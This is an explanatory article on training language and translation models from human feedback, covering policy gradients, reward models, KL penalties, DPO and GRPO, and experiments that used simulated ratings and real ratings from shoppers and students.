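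The scores in these experiments came from a toxicity classifier, a detector of personal information and a program that checks Python style. No person rated the text, despite the paper's title. Korbak and colleagues used the same three programs to evaluate the finished models, so a model that had learned to write offensive text the classifier missed would still have improved its score.

### Using the score directly

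None of these losses directly maximises the score that people give. Reinforcement learning does, by trying to raise the policy's average reward:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_y p_\theta(y \mid x)\, r(x,y)$$

Only the probabilities here depend on the parameters. A standard identity, $\nabla p = p \nabla \log p$, turns the derivative of this sum into an average over outputs that the policy produces:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[(r(x,y) - b)\, \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

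This is the policy gradient. It means that developers can sample some outputs, ask people to score them, and estimate the direction in which to change the parameters. The number $b$ is a baseline, usually an estimate of the average reward. Subtracting it doesn't change the result on average, because the probabilities always add up to one, but a good baseline makes the estimate less noisy. Written as a loss for one sampled output, the formula becomes

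$$L(\theta) = -(r(x,y) - b) \log p_\theta(y \mid x)$$

with $r - b$ treated as a constant. Lowering this loss makes an output more likely if it scored above the baseline, and less likely if it scored below.

For the three translations, the gradient for each logit is the translation's probability times the gap between its score and the average of 0.5:

| | "head city" | "Light" | "Severe" |
|---|---|---|---|
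| Imitating "Severe" only | −0.60 | −0.30 | +0.90 |
| Policy gradient | −0.30 | +0.15 | +0.15 |

At first, the policy gradient makes both the "Light" and "Severe" translations more likely, since both score above the model's average. As the "head city" translation becomes rarer, that average rises. Once it passes 1, "Light" is below average and training starts to make it less likely.

If developers keep collecting approved outputs from the current model and training it to imitate them, the effect is on average the same as a policy gradient with a reward of 1 for approved outputs and 0 for all others. The policy gradient can do better because it can also use rewards between 0 and 1.

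However, these numbers are averages over many samples. If the reader scores only the "Light" translation, the update to the logits is −0.30, +0.35 and −0.05, so the best translation becomes less likely. Correcting this reliably takes many samples, each with a fresh score, and there can be far more samples than people can rate. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) used 2 million sampled outputs for each run of reinforcement learning but at most about 60,000 human judgements, so a trained model had to supply the rest of the scores.

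### Where the learned reward came from

The idea of learning a reward from people is older than its use in large language models. In 2009, W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone presented TAMER, a framework in which a person trains an agent by giving it rewards, which the agent learns to predict. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2021) describes how other researchers used people's preferences to train policies directly or to learn reward functions. These early experiments mostly involved simple tasks that an agent could learn quickly.

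*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the approach up to neural networks and harder tasks. The system repeated three steps in parallel. An agent practised a task, people picked the better of two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and a reward model learned to predict their choices. The agent then trained on the predicted rewards. Most comparisons took people three to five seconds.

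The researchers first chose tasks that already had a written reward, which they hid from the agent and used only to measure its progress. On eight simulated robotics tasks, training with 700 human comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward. Results on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each, were more mixed. The agent learned a good deal in most games but never got past the first level of Q\*bert, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. In the racing game Enduro, it did better than a standard agent trained on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking other cars. The human results come from a single run on each task, so small differences between tasks may be due to luck.

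They then tried behaviours for which no reward existed. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips using 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. This is the paper's strongest case for human feedback, because most people can recognise a backflip, but few could write a formula for one or control the robot well enough to demonstrate it. The researchers gave this feedback themselves, so the result doesn't show how well untrained people would have done.

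People need to keep giving feedback as the agent improves, because it may find behaviour that never appeared in the early clips. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, the reward model learned only part of the true goal. In Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies.

### Fitting a reward model

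If people give ratings, a reward model $r_\phi$, with parameters $\phi$, can learn to predict them by regression. The loss is the squared difference between the predicted score and the human rating $h$:

$$L(\phi) = \left(r_\phi(x,y) - h(x,y)\right)^2$$

Training on absolute scores is simple, but it depends on consistent ratings. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people struggled to give consistent scores. Christiano and colleagues had the same trouble, and chose comparisons mainly for that reason.

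To learn a reward from comparisons, researchers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every output has a hidden score, and that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one output to the other:

$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l) = \sigma\left(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\right), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

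Two outputs with equal scores each win half the time. A one-point lead gives a 73% chance of winning, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Similarly, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

The reward model's loss is the negative log of the probability that it gave to the person's actual choice, where $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser:

$$L(\phi) = -\log \sigma\left(r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l)\right)$$

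If the reward model scores "Severe" one point higher than "Light" and the reader prefers "Severe", the loss is 0.31. If the reader prefers "Light", the loss is 1.31, and training will narrow the gap or reverse it.

Some papers leave out the minus sign in this formula. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) includes it, but *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) omits it when reproducing their loss. *Bridging the Gap* also omits it, as do Ziegler and colleagues in their version for choosing the best of four outputs. Minimising those formulas as written would train a reward model to give its highest scores to the outputs that people rejected. The sign is right if the loss falls when the winner's score rises. Some papers, including Korbak's, give a quantity to maximise instead, which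 should have no minus sign.

Ranking several responses at once is a quick way to collect many comparisons. For OpenAI's InstructGPT models, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), people ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of nine responses contains 36 pairwise comparisons. Comparisons from the same prompt overlap heavily, and the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset, so they processed each prompt's comparisons together.

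The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding ten points to every output's reward doesn't change the loss. A reward of 3 therefore has no meaning by itself. The InstructGPT team shifted the scores so that human-written demonstrations averaged zero, which gives the rewards a reference point.

The model also assumes that a single set of scores can explain everybody's choices. The people who labelled the InstructGPT training data agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If half the labellers for a dataset prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, the reward model will learn that length hardly matters, even though it matters to both groups.

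### Keeping the policy near its starting point

Developers can now run reinforcement learning with the reward model's scores in place of human ones. But the reward model has learned from a limited set of outputs, and it may give high scores to strange text that nobody would like. Training the policy too hard against it leads to over-optimisation. The usual precaution is a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

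$$\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

The complete loss rewards high scores and penalises drift:

$$L(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}\left[r_\phi(x,y)\right] + \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_0)$$

Developers often subtract the penalty from each output's reward. Suppose training has raised the probability of the "Severe" translation from 0.1 to 0.4. The log of 0.4/0.1 is 1.39, so with $\beta = 1$ the translation's reward drops from 2 to 0.61. Ziegler and colleagues took the idea from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues, who had used it to train chatbots.

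The penalty keeps the policy close to text that the reward model can score reliably. Stiennon and colleagues point out that it also stops the policy from settling on a single kind of output. In some of Ziegler's experiments, people judged only the style of a text, such as how positive it was, and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic.

This loss has an exact solution, which we can find by combining its two parts. Up to a constant, the loss equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the policy and the following distribution:

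$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, p_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best possible policy is $p^*$ itself. The number $Z(x)$ just makes the probabilities add up to one. For the thunderstorm translations with $\beta = 1$, the three products are 0.6 × 1, 0.3 × 2.72 and 0.1 × 7.39. Dividing by their sum, 2.15, gives the middle row of this table:

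| $\beta$ | "head city" | "Light" | "Severe" | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 |
| 0.1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

With a large $\beta$, the feedback hardly changes the policy. With a small one, the policy nearly always chooses the output with the highest reward, which is what we want unless the reward is wrong, when it becomes dangerous. Even at $\beta = 1$, the wrong weather report is slightly more likely than the correct one, because the original model favoured it so strongly. No formula gives the right value of $\beta$, so developers must find it by experiment.

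Reward weighting leads to the same $p^*$ if the model imitates texts drawn from $p_0$ with weights of $\exp(r/\beta)$, at least with unlimited data and a perfect fit. It still did poorly in Korbak's experiments, so two methods can share an ideal solution and perform very differently in practice.

### Training directly on preferences

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, used this solution to do without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts by rearranging the formula to get the reward from the policy:

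$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In the example with $\beta = 1$, the log ratios are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23, and $\log Z$ is 0.77. Adding $\log Z$ to each log ratio gives back the reader's scores of 0, 1 and 2. So anyone who knows how the best policy differs from the starting model can work out which rewards it was trained on.

For real text, nobody can calculate $Z(x)$, because it is a sum over every possible output. But the Bradley–Terry loss only uses the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. Putting the policy being trained in place of $p^*$ gives the DPO loss:

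$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{p_0(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{p_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs only a set of comparisons and a frozen copy of the starting model. Each training step makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the step is larger when the model being trained ranks the two the wrong way round. Rafailov and colleagues found that a simpler version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate. In their experiments, on models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as or better than standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and answering single questions. It was also much easier to run, because the model doesn't have to generate new text during training.

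The drawback is that a lower DPO loss doesn't guarantee a better policy, because the loss doesn't directly measure outputs that aren't in the comparisons. Suppose that the data contain only comparisons of "Severe" with "Light", and that "Severe" always wins. The loss starts at 0.69. Training then lowers the probability of "Severe" from 0.1 to 0.08 and that of "Light" from 0.3 to 0.05. "Light" has fallen much further proportionally, so with $\beta = 1$ the loss improves to 0.19. But the remaining probability has gone to the "head city" translation, which rises to 0.87, and the average score drops from 0.5 to 0.21. Training needn't go this way, and a few comparisons that include "head city" would discourage it.

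Fixed comparisons can also become out of date, much as they did in Pong. If the policy starts making a new kind of mistake, nobody will notice until someone collects comparisons of its new outputs. Ziegler and colleagues saw this problem with reward models. In 71% of cases, people preferred Reddit summaries from a policy whose reward model had kept learning from new comparisons to summaries from one whose comparisons all came from the original model. New comparisons made no difference for simple changes of style. Developers can reduce the problem in both methods by repeating the cycle of sampling, comparison and training.

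### Which methods developers use now

Recent textbooks and surveys agree on the main options, though they are a better guide to the methods practitioners learn than to the exact mix any company uses in its latest model. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) still teaches the sequence OpenAI used for InstructGPT, which is to train the model by imitation, fit a reward model to comparisons, and then apply reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) covers the many variants of DPO and gives simplicity and stability as DPO's main attractions.

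Most of the recent changes to reinforcement learning concern the baseline and the size of each update. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online textbook on RLHF, Lambert explains that early systems mostly used a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO). PPO limits how far one update can move the policy. It also trains a large value model to estimate how well an output is going at each token. With the policy, the reward model and the frozen starting model, this makes four large models to keep in memory.

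Newer methods drop the value model. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), for example, samples several outputs for the same prompt and compares each one's reward with the group's average. If four translations score 0, 0, 1 and 2, the average is 0.75, so training makes the last two more likely and the first two less likely. Lambert describes GRPO as particularly popular for reasoning tasks, where a program can often replace the reward model by checking the answer.

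Imitation still usually comes before any of these methods. Conditioning on feedback has had some use outside small experiments. Korbak and colleagues note that Google's PaLM 2, a large model from 2023, used control markers for toxicity in a fraction of its pretraining text.

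## What did machine translation show when the ratings were simulated?

Translation was a natural first test of learning from ratings because rating a translation is much quicker than writing a reference translation. In some settings, people only have time to give a rating. Sokolov and colleagues give the example of live speech translation, where a listener might have time to rate each sentence but could hardly correct it.

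Translation also suited researchers because they already had millions of sentences with reference translations. They could hide a reference from the model, score the model's output against it, and give the model only the score. The early studies used these simulated ratings because they cost almost nothing and anyone could repeat the experiments.

### One translation, one score

Sokolov and colleagues called their method bandit structured prediction. "Structured" means the output is a sequence of words instead of a single label. In each round, the system samples one translation of a new sentence, receives a score for it, and updates its parameters with the policy gradient.

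In their first translation experiment, the system only learned to reorder candidate translations rather than write new ones. The candidates came from an older kind of translation system trained on parliamentary debates, and the new material was news commentary. Learning from scores alone raised BLEU from 25.8 to 27.1, while a system trained on reference translations of news reached 28.5.

Kreutzer and colleagues extended the method to neural networks. They trained a French–English model on 1.6 million sentence pairs from the European Parliament, then adapted it to new material using only simulated scores. BLEU rose from 27.2 to 31.3 on news commentary and from 24.4 to 30.2 on TED talks. Training the original model further on news references instead gave 33.3, so the simulated scores achieved about two thirds of the gain from references. They also reduced BLEU on parliamentary text less, from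 31.8 to 29.9, compared with 27.1 after training on the news references.

Part of the improvement came from using the average of past scores as a baseline. The gain on news commentary was 2.9 points without the baseline and 4.1 with it.

The team also simulated choices between two translations. About 14,000 choices were enough to gain 1.7 points on news commentary, but on TED talks the choices made almost no difference.

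### A critic to share out the credit

A single score for a whole sentence doesn't show which words raised or lowered it. Actor-critic methods address this by training a second network, the critic, alongside the policy, or actor. The critic predicts the score from the words produced so far.

Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues published an actor-critic method for translation in 2017. Nguyen and colleagues say its critic estimates the final score to expect from each possible next word. After "Light thunderstorm over the", for example, it would give estimates for "capital", "city" and every other word in the vocabulary. Training can then adjust the probabilities of all these words, including those the model didn't choose.

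But Bahdanau's critic had access to the reference translation during training, and the program could compute a reward after each word. Neither is possible when a user rates a finished translation. Nguyen's team tried the method with ratings alone and couldn't get reasonable results. One problem is that such a critic often overestimates the value of words the model rarely produces, because there are few scores to correct those estimates.

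They switched to advantage actor-critic (A2C), whose critic makes only one estimate at each point, the average final score to expect from the text so far. For a sampled translation with score $r$, the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(r(x,y) - V(y_{<t}, x)\right) \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

where $V$ is the critic's estimate, which training treats as a constant here. The critic learns separately by minimising the squared difference between its estimates and the scores that arrive.

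If the model produces the "head city", "Light" and "Severe" translations with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and a reader scores them 0, 1 and 2, a perfect critic predicts the average score of 0.5 before the first word. Once the model has written "Light", only one translation is possible, so the critic predicts 1. If the reader then gives it a 1, the first word gets credit of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 and the later words get none, because only the choice of the first word affected the score. A real critic is less accurate, but using one can still spread credit more sensibly than using a single score for the whole sentence.

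Nguyen's team first trained translation models for German–English and Chinese–English, each on reference translations of about 190,000 sentences from TED talks. They then trained the models on simulated ratings in a single pass over roughly 165,000 sentences. BLEU on unseen test sentences rose by 1.8 points for German–English and 0.9 for Chinese–English. A pass over the same sentences with reference translations instead of ratings raised it by 1.5 and 1.2 points, so the ratings seem to have improved the models about as much as the references did.

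This comparison favors the ratings, however, because over 95% of the sentences in the rating stage had already appeared with their references in the first stage, so the models had little left to learn from the references. When the models began with only one pass of ordinary training, references added 3.9 and 2.3 points, while ratings added only 1.6 and 0.9.

### Making the scores more like human ratings

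Unlike people's star ratings, BLEU scores are consistent and finely graded. Nguyen's team therefore distorted the scores in three ways during the rating stage.

Rounding the scores to a few levels made them coarser, and raising them to a power skewed them. With a power of 4, a score of 0.3 drops to 0.008, as if the rater were very harsh. A power below 1 imitates a generous rater.

To make the simulated ratings noisy, the team studied 7,200 translations that several crowd workers had each rated from 0 to 100. The workers agreed fairly well about very good and very bad translations, but a translation with an average of 50 could easily get anything from 20 to 80. The team then added random noise of matching size to each simulated rating.

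The table applies these distortions to two of the thunderstorm translations, starting from their smoothed BLEU scores. The last column shows how much the distortions reduced the models' improvement, measured by the average score of the translations they produced during the rating stage.

| Simulated rater | "Severe" (BLEU 0.38) | "Light" (BLEU 0.75) | Effect on improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses six levels | 0.4 | 0.8 | None |
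| Uses two levels | 0 | 1 | Smaller, but still at least one point |
| As noisy as the crowd workers | Usually 0.14 to 0.62 | Usually 0.58 to 0.92 | About 30% lower |
| Very generous (power of 0.25) | 0.79 | 0.93 | Up to 7% lower |
| Very harsh (power of 4) | 0.02 | 0.32 | Up to 35% lower |

These results are encouraging for the use of a five-star scale. Moderate harshness or generosity hardly mattered either, probably because it doesn't change the order of the scores. But noise can reverse the order of two translations, and the models got worse quickly when the noise exceeded the level in the human data.

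### A competition on product descriptions

*A Shared Task on Bandit Learning for Machine Translation* (Sokolov, Kreutzer and colleagues, 2017) describes a public test of these methods organised by Amazon and Heidelberg University. Competitors had to adapt a German–English translator to Amazon's product descriptions. A server sent them about 1.3 million sentences one at a time, accepted one translation of each, and returned its smoothed BLEU score.

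Editors had rewritten many of the reference translations for shoppers, so a correct translation could get a low score for using different words. For "brenndauer: mindestens 40 stunden", the reference was "40 hour minimum burn time". A literal translation such as "burning time: at least 40 hours" shares only "time" and "40" with it.

Dividing each system's total reward by the number of sentences gives these averages:

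| System | Learned from the scores? | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the German | No | 0.05 |
| Older statistical system | No | 0.177 |
| Best learning version of a statistical system | Yes | 0.174 |
| Neural system | No | 0.171 |
| The same neural system with the policy gradient | Yes | 0.183 |
| The same, with an average-score baseline | Yes | 0.164 |
| University of Maryland, selected training data | No | 0.191 |
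| Neural system trained on the hidden references | No | 0.601 |

The best learner improved on its starting system by about 7%, but a system that did not use the scores beat it. *The UMD Neural Machine Translation Systems at WMT17 Bandit Learning Task* (Sharaf, Feng and colleagues, 2017) describes how the Maryland team collected German product descriptions in advance, then retrained its translator on the sentences in the permitted training data that most resembled those descriptions.

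Averages over the whole run are hard for a learning system to score well on, because they include the poor translations it tries along the way. When Maryland added A2C to its translator, exploration initially lowered its score by about 3 BLEU points, and the system needed about 40,000 scored sentences to recover. A software bug spoiled its final run, so we don't know how far it would have improved. The 0.601 in the last row is also an unfair target, because that system had trained on the reference translations of the same sentences.

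### Did the models learn from the score at all?

By the end of the 2010s, researchers disagreed about whether reinforcement learning was worth the effort in translation. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) found it unstable but got competitive results on large tasks. The review *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) concluded that reinforcement learning rarely improved on strong systems.

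Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) raised a more damaging objection in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They trained a German–English model with a BLEU reward, and its score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every translation a reward of 1, regardless of quality, the score rose almost as much, to 30.72.

A constant reward contains no information about quality, but it can still change a model. Each translation becomes more likely when it is sampled, and the model in the thunderstorm example samples "head city" 60% of the time. Averaged over all possible samples, these changes cancel out. But in an actual training run, a translation that becomes more likely also tends to be sampled more often, which raises its probability further. Probability therefore tends to concentrate on a few outputs, usually those that were already most likely.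 Choshen and colleagues call this the peakiness effect, and they suspected that it explained at least part of the improvement in BLEU.

They also doubted that the policy gradient could make a good token more likely if the model gave it a low probability, because the model would rarely sample it. They simulated the choice of a single token, with the highest reward for the correct one. After 100,000 updates, the correct token became the model's first choice only if it had started in second place. If it had started below fourth place, its probability had barely moved after a million updates. In their translation model, when the first choice was wrong, the correct token was outside the top three about half the time.

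Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, replied that Choshen's team had tested the method on the same data the model had already trained on, which left little to learn. They compared a model that had already trained on the TED talks used for reinforcement learning with one that had trained on different text, mostly news and parliamentary debates.

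| Training on TED talks | BLEU, familiar material | BLEU, new material |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient with BLEU reward | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| The same, with an average-score baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples per sentence | 34.68 | 27.08 |
| Imitating the references | – | 29.38 |

On new material, an informative reward raised the model's scores by up to 4.5 points with the policy gradient, after some tuning of how widely the model explored, and 6.7 with minimum risk training. With a constant reward, scores fell during training, and a lower learning rate gave a gain of only 0.09 points. The constant reward also made the model's most probable words more dominant than any informative reward did. If this effect, called peakiness, were the main cause of better translations, the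 constant reward should have helped the most.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer make the stronger case that rewards matter, at least when a model has something to learn from them. Their results don't explain why a constant reward added 0.4 points in Choshen's experiment and almost nothing in theirs. The teams also got conflicting results from subtracting a baseline, which stopped Choshen's model from learning but helped in Kiegeland and Kreutzer's experiments. Differences in set-up probably account for some of this.

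Choshen and colleagues were still right to distrust small gains and to stress how much the results depend on the starting model. Kiegeland and Kreutzer agree that these methods would fail if they started from a random model.

The basic policy gradient also did poorly in a later comparison. Donato, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *MAD for Robust Reinforcement Learning in Machine Translation*, found that it barely changed average BLEU across nine tasks, which went from 25.9 to 25.8. Their own method raised the average to 27.8. It samples 12 translations of each sentence and compares each score with the average for that sentence, much as GRPO does, so that a translation doesn't earn credit just because the sentence was easy. However, it needs up to 12 scores per sentence, which is a lot to ask of a user, though easy for a program to provide.

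### What a simulated rating leaves out

The case for human feedback is that nobody can write down a good reward for translation. Yet these experiments used a written reward, BLEU or a similar metric, and computed it from reference translations that were supposed to be unavailable. Developers who had those references would usually get better results by training on them directly, as the last row of Kiegeland and Kreutzer's table shows. The experiments therefore test whether an algorithm can learn from one number per sentence, but not whether human ratings are worth learning from.

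Nguyen's distortions don't close this gap, because they all start from BLEU, and adding noise to a wrong ranking doesn't correct it. Every simulated rater in the table tends to prefer the "Light" translation to the "Severe" one, whereas a bilingual reader would prefer "Severe". Real raters might therefore be more useful than the simulations suggest, since they can recognise a good paraphrase. They might also be less useful if they reward fluent translations that get the meaning wrong.

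The researchers also measured success mainly with BLEU, so a model that had learned to exploit the metric would have seemed to translate well. Kreutzer's team used reference translations to decide which version of each model to keep. A developer with only user ratings would need another way to notice that training had started to make the model worse.

Simulation also leaves out the work of collecting ratings from people. Kreutzer's best result on news commentary used about 755,000 scores for 40,000 sentences, or around 19 per sentence. At ten seconds per rating, one person would need about 2,100 hours to provide them.

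## What happened when real people rated the translations?

In 2018, the first attempt to train a neural translation model on ratings from real users failed. The ratings came from eBay shoppers, and randomly shuffled ratings worked just as well. Another study that year, by two of the same researchers and a new colleague, got a modest improvement from a few hundred translations that students had rated more carefully.

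### Star ratings from eBay shoppers

Shoppers on eBay's Spanish site saw product titles machine-translated from English. If they moved the mouse over a title, the site showed them the original and invited them to rate the translation from one to five stars. *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) used about 148,000 of these ratings, covering 69,412 titles.

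The researchers started with a model that had never trained on product titles, so it had much room to improve. Its BLEU score was 28.4. Training directly on the ratings gave 28.2, and adding a reward model gave 28.4. Direct training also gave 28.2 when the researchers shuffled the ratings so that each translation had a random score.

The training methods didn't cause the problem. They reached 30.2 and 31.1 with simulated ratings, computed from reference translations, for about 62,000 titles. Shuffling those ratings eliminated the gain.

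The star ratings contained little information about translation quality. Half the titles had a perfect five stars. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the translations again, and their scores had no correlation with the shoppers'. For example, the annotators gave an average of 4.7 stars to a translated title for bean seeds that shoppers had given one star. The shoppers may have been right to rate it low, because the translation left "Bean Bush" in English and split up the name of a variety called Purple King. But the annotators hardly agreed with one another either (0.12 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), perhaps because product titles are often strings of keywords.

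Shoppers may also have been rating the photo, the product or their experience of buying it. Kreutzer and colleagues couldn't rule out malicious ratings.

The reward model learned almost nothing from the star ratings. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.12 with the real ratings, compared with 0.88 for a model that learned to predict BLEU. Training the translation model against it raised the predicted ratings but did not improve the translations, because the reward model gave high scores to translations with serious faults.

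The researchers did improve the model by training it on the logged translations from eBay's existing system as if they were references. Using only the five-star translations raised BLEU to 34.4, but a random selection of the same size gave 34.2, and the full set gave 34.5. The ratings therefore added nothing, and the gain came from learning how the old system translated product titles.

### A signal from the shoppers' searches

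The eBay team had more success with feedback that shoppers didn't know they were giving. When a shopper typed a search in Spanish, eBay translated it into English, found matching products, and showed their titles in Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, eBay stored the search along with the original and translated titles.

A click suggests that the product was relevant, and the search shows which words the shopper would use for it. The researchers therefore scored a translated title by the share of the search words that it contained:

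$$\text{recall}(y, q) = \frac{\text{number of words in } q \text{ that also occur in } y}{\text{number of words in } q}$$

Here $q$ is the search and $y$ is the translated title. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta" (bicycle lock) and clicked on a title that contained "bicicleta" but had "cerradura" for "lock", so the title scored 0.5. The paper's printed formula divides by the length of the title instead, which would give about 0.13, but its example uses the version above.

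The team discarded searches that were the same in both languages, and those where the product's English title contained hardly any of the translated search words. This left about 164,000 examples, 15% of the original collection. In training, they rewarded each matching word separately and counted near-matches in spelling. They also trained the model partly to imitate the logged translations, because otherwise it would have learned to write only search words.

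| Training | BLEU | Edit rate (lower is better) | Search words found in the title |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.4 | 57.6 | 46% |
| Logged translations only | 34.4 | 47.9 | 63% |
| Logged translations and search words | 34.5 | 46.9 | 68% |

The last row is a large improvement on the first, but most of it came from imitating the old system. The search words themselves added five percentage points to the share of search words found and almost nothing to BLEU. (The paper's text puts the total gain in search words at 12 points, but its table shows 22.)

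The examples suggest that the signal mainly improved the choice of words. The model learned to translate "drill" as "taladro", which matches a reference translation, instead of "perforadora". In another title, it translated "makeup brushes" correctly but rendered "foundation" as "fundación", which means a charitable foundation. Nobody rated the new translations, so we don't know how shoppers would have judged such changes.

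Searches probably worked better than star ratings because they contain Spanish words that a shopper chose for a practical purpose. That makes them more informative than a rating, and closer to a small piece of a reference translation. However, few translation services have a search box that produces such data.

### Eight hundred translations and thirty raters

The eBay result left open whether human ratings in general are too unreliable to learn from, or only those given by passing shoppers. *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning* (Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler, 2018) tested this with university students fluent in German and English.

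The researchers took 400 German sentences from TED talks and translated each with two models, one of which had been trained on TED talks. They chose sentences whose two translations were similar in length but differed clearly in their overlap with a reference translation. Sixteen students rated the 800 translations one at a time on a five-point scale, and another fourteen compared them in pairs, choosing the better one or stating no preference. Neither group saw the reference translations, and some items appeared twice to check whether each student answered consistently.

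Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.23 for ratings and 0.24 for pairwise choices. Both figures are low, since an alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. Some students were stricter than others, so the researchers adjusted each student's ratings for that student's average and spread, which raised alpha for ratings to 0.28. There is no similar correction for pairwise choices.

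The students who rated translations struggled to weigh different kinds of error against each other, and to score long sentences with only a few, serious mistakes. Those who compared pairs had trouble when the two translations were similar, or bad in similar ways. On average, the students found comparing slightly easier than rating.

Kreutzer and colleagues then used the judgements to adapt a general German–English model to TED talks. They either trained on the 800 logged scores directly, or first trained a reward model and used it to score new translations. For comparison, they repeated this with simulated scores for the same translations.

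| Source of the reward | BLEU with simulated scores | BLEU with human judgements |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.0 | 27.0 |
| Logged scores, used directly | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Reward model trained on pairs | 27.8 | 27.8 |
| Reward model trained on ratings | 28.2 | 28.1 |
| A new score for every sampled translation | 32.5 | – |

Training on human judgements worked almost exactly as well as training on simulated ones in every available comparison. The small number of scores limited the model's improvement. Unlimited simulated scores raised its performance by 5.5 points, and reference translations could have raised it by about 7. Scores for 800 translations raised it by about one point, and training a reward model on them was the better way to use them because it could score translations that none of the student raters had seen.

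However, that one point doesn't come from the students' ratings alone. To stop the reward model from overfitting to such a small dataset, the researchers also trained it on 90,000 translations of other text with BLEU-based scores. On average, four out of every five training batches came from these translations. The main results don't include a reward model trained only on the BLEU-based scores, so we can't tell how much the students' ratings added.

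The researchers also measured success by BLEU and two other scores that compare translations with reference translations. No one read the final translations to see whether they had improved. When Google's system gained 0.8 BLEU points from reinforcement learning, human raters saw no improvement, so a reader may not notice much difference from a gain of 1.1 points.

### Are ratings or comparisons better?

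People agreed more when they rated translations (0.51) than when they compared pairs of them (0.39). In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) concluded from this that comparing translations is not easier than rating them, and objected that researchers often take the advantages of comparisons for granted. Many later projects, including OpenAI's, chose comparisons because people struggled to give consistent scores.

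In the student experiment, ratings were more reliable than pairwise comparisons after the researchers dropped the least consistent raters, which left eight of the sixteen students who gave ratings and five of the fourteen who compared pairs. When the researchers instead removed the most disputed translations, comparisons had a slightly higher reliability score, 0.35 to 0.32. Students who compared pairs also agreed with themselves more often, although with so few people this may be due to chance. The experiment gives good reason to doubt that comparisons are always more reliable than ratings, but it doesn't show that ratings are more reliable than comparisons.

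The finding that ratings train a better reward model than comparisons also depends on the setting. The same 800 translations produced 800 scores but only 400 comparisons. The Bradley–Terry loss also uses only the difference between two translations of the same sentence, so the reward model doesn't learn whether a translation of one sentence is better than a translation of another. Yet Kreutzer and colleagues tested their reward models by ranking translations of many different sentences, which puts the model trained on comparisons at a disadvantage. Their reinforcement learning had a similar problem, because it compared each reward with a running average over different sentences.

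By contrast, chatbot developers usually compare responses to the same prompt and can start from a large pretrained language model, so a reward model needs less data to learn what a good answer looks like. Their raters also have no source sentence to check against. Two raters can agree that a translation leaves out half the original but may have very different ideas about what makes a poem worth four stars out of five.

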